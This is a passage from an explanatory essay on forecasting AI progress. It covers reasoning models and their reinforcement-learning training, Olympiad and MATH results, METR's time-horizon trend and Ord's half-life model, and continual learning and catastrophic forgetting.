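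One of Marcus's own experiments, from 1997, shows what worried him. He trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. They repeated new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 for 15, for instance. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, and the networks had learned to put a 0 there. A one-line program that copies a variable x works for odd and even numbers alike. Marcus therefore wanted engineers to combine neural networks, which are good at perception, with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols.

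He came closest to a forecast when he remarked that "major progress might quickly follow" if systems could set their own goals and reason more abstractly.

Two years later, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus called for hybrid designs, a large store of knowledge, reasoning, and an internal model of whatever situation the system is dealing with. He gave GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, a story about six frogs on a log in which two left and three joined, and GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. But he wrote that reasoning was "not necessarily the bottleneck", because supplying it with the right information might be harder.

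He was much more definite about the technique than about the date, which he hinted at only with the decade in the title. He wrote that robust AI would "necessarily" combine learning with symbols, and that hoping for reasoning to emerge from ever larger training sets was "like waiting for a miracle".

Bengio addressed NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2019. His slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, borrow a distinction from psychology. System 1 is fast, intuitive and unconscious. System 2 is slow, sequential and verbal, and it does the planning and reasoning. He labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL", and gave no more specific timing. His long list of what deep learning still needed for human-level AI included coping with unfamiliar situations, understanding cause and effect, and better models of the world.

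Bengio came closer than Marcus to naming the ingredients of today's reasoning models, although some of the designs he proposed, such as networks of small modules that interact only occasionally, did not produce them. In the abstract of his talk, he correctly identified attention, which lets a network select the information it needs, and progress in deep reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, as developments that were starting to make System 2 possible. On his last slide, he also correctly hypothesized that a good System 1 had to come first.

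Marcus and Bengio debated each other that same month. Judging by the readings on MontrealAI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, they were soon arguing about what counts as deep learning.

"Reasoning" names a capability rather than a technique, just as "a small lamp that lasts" described the aim of both Edison's heat regulator and his carbon thread. Marcus and Bengio agreed fairly well about the capability but proposed different techniques, so even a forecaster who trusted both would not have known whose progress to watch.

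### How a model learns to work in steps

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and spends roughly the same amount of computation on each. If it writes out the intermediate steps of a hard sum instead of answering immediately, it gets hundreds of tokens' worth of computation rather than one, and it can use its earlier results. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make a large model do this, and they called the method chain-of-thought prompting.

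Training can then improve the steps. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi and a colleague, Abram, debate when AGI will arrive, and Abram explains why the new training mattered. A model that only imitates human text is limited to what people can write in bulk. If people rate its answers, the limit becomes what people can recognise as good. If a computer can check the answers, neither limit applies, because the model can practise on many problems and keep what works.

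In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Because habits such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake tend to lead to right answers, they become more common over many problems without anyone having to mark the individual steps.

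If all eight attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will get at least one right in 57% of groups of eight, but a model with a 0.1% chance will in only 0.8%. The technique therefore needs a model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time. It had to wait for good language models, much as the carbon lamp had to wait for a good pump.

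The training may also improve consistency more than ability. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after the training. The trained models solved more problems on the first try, but with enough tries the original models solved as many or more. Researchers at Nvidia found that longer training added new abilities, so the question isn't settled.

### Three laboratories in four months

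OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought well, and that accuracy rose with both more training and more time to think. It kept the details of the training method secret and hid the raw reasoning from users.

In *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, Bengio reports that o1 scored 83% on the AIME, an American qualifying exam for the Olympiad, compared with about 13% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI got the 83% by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, while o1 averaged 74% on a single attempt. Bengio also notes that o1 still struggled with the more complex planning tasks.

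On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi k1.5. Both published their methods. DeepSeek also described R1-Zero, an experimental version that it trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing the model worked solutions. Its single-attempt score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. The finished R1 reached 79.8% and k1.5 reached 77.5%.

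By January other teams knew that o1 worked and roughly what it consisted of, so these were not three independent discoveries. A team that knows a search will succeed can put far more into it. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' output, although users had never seen o1's raw reasoning, the part most worth copying.

R1 and k1.5 look more independent of each other. They came out together but used different training formulas, and both teams found they could do without elaborate extras such as search trees and separate graders for each step. But both teams could draw on the same public research and had seen o1. The second solution came about four months after the first, much sooner than in the model with ten groups, where no group learns from the winner.

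The solver was the company whose GPT-2 Marcus had used as his main example of what wouldn't work.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

Other people did forecast progress in mathematical reasoning with numbers and dates. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from school competitions, on which the best model scored 6.9%. From the trend in model size, they estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to reach 40%. They concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms.

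That summer Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, paid experienced forecasters to predict the best score in later years. At the end of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025.

| Event | Forecast in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MATH score by June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% by September 2024 |
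| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Christiano) | 8% chance | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Yudkowsky) | At least 16% chance | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, about 10²³ times fewer than the trend in model size had implied it would need. Google trained it on a large amount of mathematical text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of many answers. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that something other than size was missing, and it started to arrive within about a year. Their trend could not predict when it would arrive because it assumed that people would keep using models the same way. Steinhardt's forecasters were not tied to that trend, but they still expected this progress to take four years when it took one.

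Minerva also shows that some of the progress in reasoning came before o1. More than two years earlier, it solved half of the MATH problems by writing out its steps and taking a majority vote among its answers.

Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the Olympiad because they disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate transforms society. Christiano expected a slightly less impressive version of anything important to come first.

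In 2024 a Google DeepMind system scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of gold. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 in July 2025. That was exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone evenly divided between them should have moved to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour, a modest change. The near miss of 2024 was also the kind of forerunner that Christiano's view predicts.

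Both men thought an AI was unlikely to win gold by 2025. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad by then, under a rule for choosing that problem in advance. No AI solved a problem chosen by that rule. In 2025, neither company's model solved the sixth problem.

### Full marks in July, 722 manuscripts in October

A year later that last problem was no longer an obstacle. In July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social-media company known abroad as RedNote, each announced that its AI system had scored a perfect 42 points. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that score. The companies received the problems after the pupils had finished and had to answer within a time limit. Within days, Deedy Das,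 an investor, gave the same questions to four other leading systems, and all four got full marks, bringing the number of systems with perfect scores to six.

These results don't settle Marcus's prediction about hybrids. Google DeepMind's 2024 system fits it quite well, since it wrote proofs in a formal language that a rule-based program checked. The gold-level models of 2025 worked in ordinary language, so the Olympiad, at least, did not require a hybrid. His supporters can reply that the checkers used in training are symbolic programs, which reopens the old argument about what counts as a hybrid. Marcus was also predicting what robust AI would need, meaning AI that applies its knowledge as dependably as an ordinary adult, and a contest for gifted teenagers doesn't test that.

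Research mathematics came next. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

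A 9% success rate is extraordinary for open research problems, though it would be hopeless for a cashier, because mathematicians can discard the failures if they have a way to identify them. In November, the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checkable proofs, noted that about 45% of the papers came with such proofs. Because mathematical results can be checked, people can rely on the ones that pass even though the model is inconsistent. The same property of mathematics made the training possible.

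### Right once or right every time

Most everyday tasks have no proof checker. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count the mugs at the front of a picture with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

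| Measure | Five best of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries within a family | 100% |
| Right on all four | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

If errors were random, a model with 96% accuracy would get four in a row right 85% of the time, and one with 98% accuracy would do so 92% of the time. The measured scores are close to those figures. If the models had always failed on a few families and always succeeded on the rest, the last row would have stayed near 96% to 98%. So the top models can solve problems in every family but sometimes fail on one variant or attempt. In 2020 Marcus called this "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases and fails unpredictably in others that look much the same.

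The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in May or June 2026. The exam is therefore harder for AI than a random set of easy questions, and it does not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. This makes 96% to 98% more impressive and the inconsistency less typical of ordinary use. Some models outside the top five did far worse, with gaps of up to 80 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

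Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share partly reflects the number of picture questions on the exam, but Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a picture, it can still get the answer wrong even when its reasoning is sound. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

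The gap in everyday reasoning in text has narrowed much further. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions about space, time and social situations, was designed to show that people with a school education beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, scored 81.9%. SimpleBench's claim that people do better has since been crossed out. Nine people are too few to establish whether a 1.8-point difference is real, but the large gap the test was designed to show has gone.

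"Reliable reasoning" covers several components. The gap in multi-step reasoning narrowed most, especially where a computer can check the answer, and the gap in consistency narrowed less. Marcus listed the two separately in 2018, as his fourth and ninth limits, so the term is vaguer than his original diagnosis.

The diagnosis mostly left out accurate vision. Marcus and Bengio both treated perception as something neural networks already did well, although Marcus's examples included a system that failed to recognise a school bus lying on its side. When models could barely count frogs in a sentence, few people would have blamed a wrong answer about a picture on poor vision. In that sense, vision was a missing component that stayed hidden until reasoning improved.

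The remaining inconsistency matters much more in a task with hundreds of dependent steps than in a single question, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything that follows. At a 3% error rate, a second attempt or a quick check will usually fix a wrong answer to a single question.

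## Long-horizon agency: a gap with a measured trend

Some people think AI already knows enough and reasons well enough but still lacks long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many dependent steps without a person directing it. An employee with this ability can work on a project for a month after one conversation with the boss, while a model that lacks it may answer every question correctly and still need somebody to check the results and decide what to do next.

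*2026*, an essay by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, contains a simple version of the claim. The firm defines AGI loosely as "the ability to figure things out" and divides it into three ingredients. Knowledge came from training on large amounts of data and reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning came with o1 in 2024. The third, iteration, means trying something, seeing that it failed and trying something else. The firm thought that coding agents had supplied iteration a few weeks before the essay, and concluded that AGI had arrived.

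This is an investor's view, as the firm admits, and investors have an interest in telling founders that the last ingredient is here. The firm's own figures also fit its conclusion badly. It estimated that agents could work reliably for about half an hour, and expected them to manage a full day by 2028 and a full year by 2034. How long an agent can work reliably is a matter of degree, unlike whether an aeroplane has a rudder, so researchers can measure it and look for a trend.

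### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurement of long-horizon agency. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first assemble a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with a program to mark each result. They pay skilled people, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

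log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length for a person and p is the model's chance of success. METR chooses a and b separately for each model to match its results as closely as possible. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it passes through 80% is its 80% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in March 2025, these were 59 and 15 minutes, according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*

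A 59-minute horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault.

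Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They expected that AI would automate many month-long tasks within five years if the trend continued and carried over to real software work.

The pace then picked up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports that by early 2026 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The same post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

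The slowdown had not come by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of transformative AI left out so much algorithmic progress, now works at METR and has also forecast this measure. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original median. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks, but it seems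 she was right to start from the trend and abandoned it too soon.

### From 27 hours to a month

Somebody who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The number of doublings from 27 hours to 167 is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it takes between nine and ten months to reach a working month, arriving in about September 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it takes 18 months, until about June 2028.

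The same calculation in March 2025, starting from 59 minutes and using a seven-month doubling time, would have given July 2029. Less than two years later, the faster pace had brought the date forward by 22 months. On an exponential trend, an error in the doubling time matters more than one in today's level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

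The calculation gives only the date when METR's curve for some public model will pass through 50% success at 167 hours, on self-contained software tasks that a program can mark. The human times come from people who are new to each task, so work that takes them a month may take much less time for someone who already knows the project. A manager can't use the date to decide when to rely on a model for a month-long project, because the model would still fail half the time. The calculation doesn't cover law or medicine, and it doesn't identify which company will get there first. It also can't date long-horizon agency, because nobody has established how long a horizon would count.

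Even the narrow event may be hard to observe. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, which is partly why it needed new ones. Timing four people on each of twenty month-long tasks would take almost seven person-years of paid work, and AI companies would have replaced the models several times before a small team finished.

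Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, think it would be difficult to extend the benchmark much beyond its present limit of about 30 hours. They also doubt that longer tasks must follow the same pattern. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. If difficulty is also flat between 27 and 167 hours, one new model could cross that whole range at once. If difficulty rises faster with task length there, the measured horizon could stall while the models kept improving at their usual rate.

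### A missing part or an accumulation of slips?

The measured trend would also make sense if long-horizon agency were not a component at all. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model has the same per-step reliability r throughout, and one fatal error ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is rⁿ, so the number of steps it has an even chance of completing is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

| Per-step reliability | Steps completed with an even chance |
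|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Halving a model's rate of fatal errors roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. A model could go from doing an afternoon's work to doing a month's by making fewer mistakes, without acquiring any new ability.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results fit quite well with a simple assumption, that an AI model has a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. The model's 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord's assumption also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

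Ord predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon, which lies between the ratios given by METR's original and revised figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR originally reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its calculations. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the horizons METR reported that month as about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

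If the half-life model is right, it shows how much the arrival date of a month-long horizon depends on the required success rate. The table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026.

| Success rate | Horizon in November 2026 | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 9 | 18 |
| 80% | 9 hours | 15 | 30 |
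| 90% | 4 hours | 19 | 37 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 31 | 61 |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 43 | 84 |

Investors at Sequoia Capital expected AI to do a day's work reliably by 2028. If "reliably" means four times out of five, then judging by the second row, the best models had apparently already managed this on METR's tasks by November 2026. Anyone who needs 99% would have to wait until mid-2029 for a month-long task, even at the faster pace. The lower rows are calculated rather than measured. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. But it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

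Several findings count against a constant failure rate, the first of them in Ord's own paper. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than a fifth of the 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts 0.4% success. Ord gives the prediction as about 6%, so people beat it by even more than he says. They may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. The result could also come from mixing people of different ability, because the best of them account for most of the successes on long tasks.

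METR's curve and Ord's also give different predictions for models on long tasks. With the original horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two curves give almost the same chance of success on tasks of up to an hour. For an eight-hour task, METR's gives about 11% and Ord's gives 0.4%. Ord judged that his curve fitted the data about as well as METR's overall, better for some models and worse for others, and he called for a proper statistical comparison.

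Failures also concentrate on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all agree only about 3% of the time. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts agreed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's usual curve predicts about 60% if attempts are independent.

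A model that fails the same task six times out of six probably lacks something the task needs, such as knowledge of a particular tool, and making fewer slips per step wouldn't help. Ord allows for part of this. Some kinds of task may have a higher failure rate per minute than others, in which case his half-life model could hold for each kind separately. But then no single half-life would describe the AI model.

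The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is also hard for him to explain. A model with a ten-minute half-life should succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks and 13% of half-hour ones, but those tasks were about equally hard. Over that range, something other than task length decided whether the model succeeded.

Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested directly how errors accumulate. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave models both the plan and the necessary knowledge. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, it had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers to a running total. Each turn was simple, so the difficulty came only from the large number of turns.

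Accuracy fell as the turns went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that didn't reason before answering made more mistakes when the record already contained some. Because each error made later ones more likely, these models would finish fewer steps than the formula predicts from their initial accuracy. When Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy stayed fairly steady at the hundredth turn. The reasoning models described earlier seem to have acquired some long-horizon agency along with their reasoning, although adding up numbers is much simpler than running a project.

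This suggests that "long-horizon agency" is mostly a name for the result of other improvements. Kwa and colleagues attribute the rising horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use. Some of the improvement also comes from software that engineers write around the model, often called a harness, which passes notes from one stretch of work to the next when the model can no longer keep everything in context.

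Recovery from mistakes has the best claim to be a distinct component. Per-step reliability counts only fatal errors, which excludes those the model catches in time. If a model makes an error on one step in a hundred but catches nine errors out of ten, its per-step reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the number of steps it can complete rises from 69 to 693. Sequoia's third ingredient, iteration, is close to this. But a model can also spoil correct work by revising it, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out, so it has to identify which of its answers are doubtful.

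### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and are marked automatically, and the model rarely has to deal with anyone else. In a review recorded in July 2026, the podcaster Wiblin (2026) called the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts he could find to measure it were rather odd, and included simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents organising live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He found the evidence of faster progress in 2026 impressive but less decisive than it first looked.

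METR largely agrees with this criticism. It compares a model to a new employee or a freelancer with no background in the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. METR found in its first paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test, since code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to accept.

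METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks beyond software research to areas including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. It finds similar exponential trends in these areas, but with time horizons of very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase requires 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the current pace and nearly two years at the older one. Work with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's would therefore be three to six years behind if its horizon grew as fast.

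That proviso is in doubt, because reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

Evidence from real workplaces mostly counts against taking the 27-hour figure literally. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index of general capability.

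The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data OpenAI and Google published about AI inside their companies. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. At METR's pace, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about a year and a half, but the delay would be much longer if the trend were slower.

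Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. He compared the internal data with horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index, not with METR's own measurements. As he discusses, an 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which cuts its horizon to about a quarter under the half-life model. If 20% are impossible, it must succeed on all the others. METR's set has fewer such tasks because METR tries them on people first. The direction of Naam's result is still believable, since METR has found the same thing on a smaller scale.

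METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

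Ten days earlier, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) had described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's finding doesn't refute them, because the gap can grow while performance on both kinds of task improves. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. If they're right, even an accurate date for a month-long horizon would be a poor guide to when companies will hand over month-long projects.

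Kapoor and his colleagues have the better case about what we can forecast a date for today. Open-ended work has no equivalent of METR's long series of measurements, and its scores depend on judges' opinions. But the opposite view, that skill on checkable tasks will carry over, is plausible. A model has to notice and repair its own mistakes to finish a 27-hour software task, and that ability should also help with open-ended work in a café.

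A figure from Google DeepMind comes closer to measuring independence at work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. So roughly one change in eight went through without that help. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress at the time, although Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, told an interviewer in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

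The 88% doesn't show what the people contributed. One engineer may have rewritten half of a change while another typed a single sentence choosing between two designs. It also counts a one-line correction and a week's work as one change each, so nobody can convert it into a time horizon. If the company regularly publishes the share, along with the hours its engineers spend on each change, forecasters will have a trend in real work to compare with METR's.

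## Continual learning and the dispute over how many pieces are missing

A typical AI model lacks continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after its developers have trained and deployed it. It starts each session with the same knowledge it had in the first, plus any notes somebody has kept for it, so an engineer who corrects it on Monday may have to make the same correction on Tuesday. New employees also need guidance, but after six months they know which tests are unreliable, which colleague to ask and how the boss likes things done.

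Some people who agree that this gap exists have predicted it will close in 2028, others in the 2030s, and one has concluded that nobody can predict when. They also disagree about whether it is the last gap or just the easiest one to see.

### Why new lessons erase old ones

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples, regardless of what else the network uses those weights for.

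A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Suppose it has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and now it must also learn to output 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new example alone changes only the first weight, because the second weight is multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the output.

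| Weights | Old question (should be 2) | New question (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, before the new lesson | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1, after training on the new question alone | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and −1, after training on both | 2 | 3 |

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to a number. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the earlier sums. The network had room for both sets of answers, but it lost the first because the second round of training left out the earlier sums. They called the effect catastrophic interference, so researchers have known about this part of the gap for 37 years.

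One remedy is to keep mixing old examples with the new ones, but this requires storing the old examples and training on them again. Another is to keep the most important weights nearly fixed. In the tiny network, freezing the first weight would preserve the old answer but prevent the network from learning the new one.

Continual learning also requires learning new lessons, not just remembering old ones. An employee can change a habit after one remark from the boss. The training that produced reasoning models relied on many attempts at each problem and a program to grade them, and both are rare in office work. A method that stopped networks from forgetting could therefore reveal another missing component, the ability to learn the right lesson from very few examples.

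### Notes, long contexts and retraining

Engineers have three partial substitutes. The first is to lengthen the context, the text a model can consult while it works. A model can pick up a great deal from its context, but the context fills up. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 80 hours of continuous speech, so a model that recorded every conversation in a busy office would run out of room within weeks.

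Stored notes last longer. The software around the model puts them back into the context when they seem relevant. They work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills. A note contains only what its writer thought to record, and the model has to find it at the right moment.

The third substitute is retraining. A company can train the next version of the model on old and new data together, which avoids most of the forgetting. But this is slow and expensive, and the new model has to suit millions of customers, so it won't learn the habits of one office.

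Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, made the best-known case that these substitutes aren't enough. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for preparing his episodes. He argued that large companies fail to get ordinary human labour out of AI because the models lack necessary abilities, not because managers are timid. He said that relying on written instructions was like teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first wrong note and giving the next pupil a page about what went wrong, so that no pupil ever learns to play. In the video version, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he forecast that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do.

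In December 2025, AI companies were paying an industry to build practice environments where models learn to use web browsers and spreadsheets. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things for themselves on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. This leaves out a third possibility, that companies might train a model on enough common tasks in advance for it to do most office work without learning much on the job. Such a model would still fall short of a strict definition of AGI.

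It is hard to tell how much the gap has narrowed since then. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a new way for language models to retain knowledge in continual learning, so at least one large company is working directly on the forgetting problem. METR's time horizons aren't designed to detect a solution, because they compare a model with someone new to the task, while continual learning matters most in comparisons with someone who has been in the job for a year.

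### One zero and two conclusions

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this by testing models on ten broad abilities, weighted equally, from a standard theory of human intelligence. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on one ability, long-term memory storage.

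In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who was one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott used the scores to estimate how much work remained. They sorted possible advances into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift like the one that produced modern language models. They considered each gap separately.

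| Gap | Evidence in 2025 | Advance they expected it to need |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about images | 43.8% for GPT-4o, 70.8% for GPT-5, 88.9% for people | Ordinary research |
| Judging whether a filmed event is physically possible | Best models barely beat chance | Probably ordinary research |
| Remembering a layout while moving through it | 38.8% for GPT-4o, 59.7% for GPT-5, still below people | Ordinary research |
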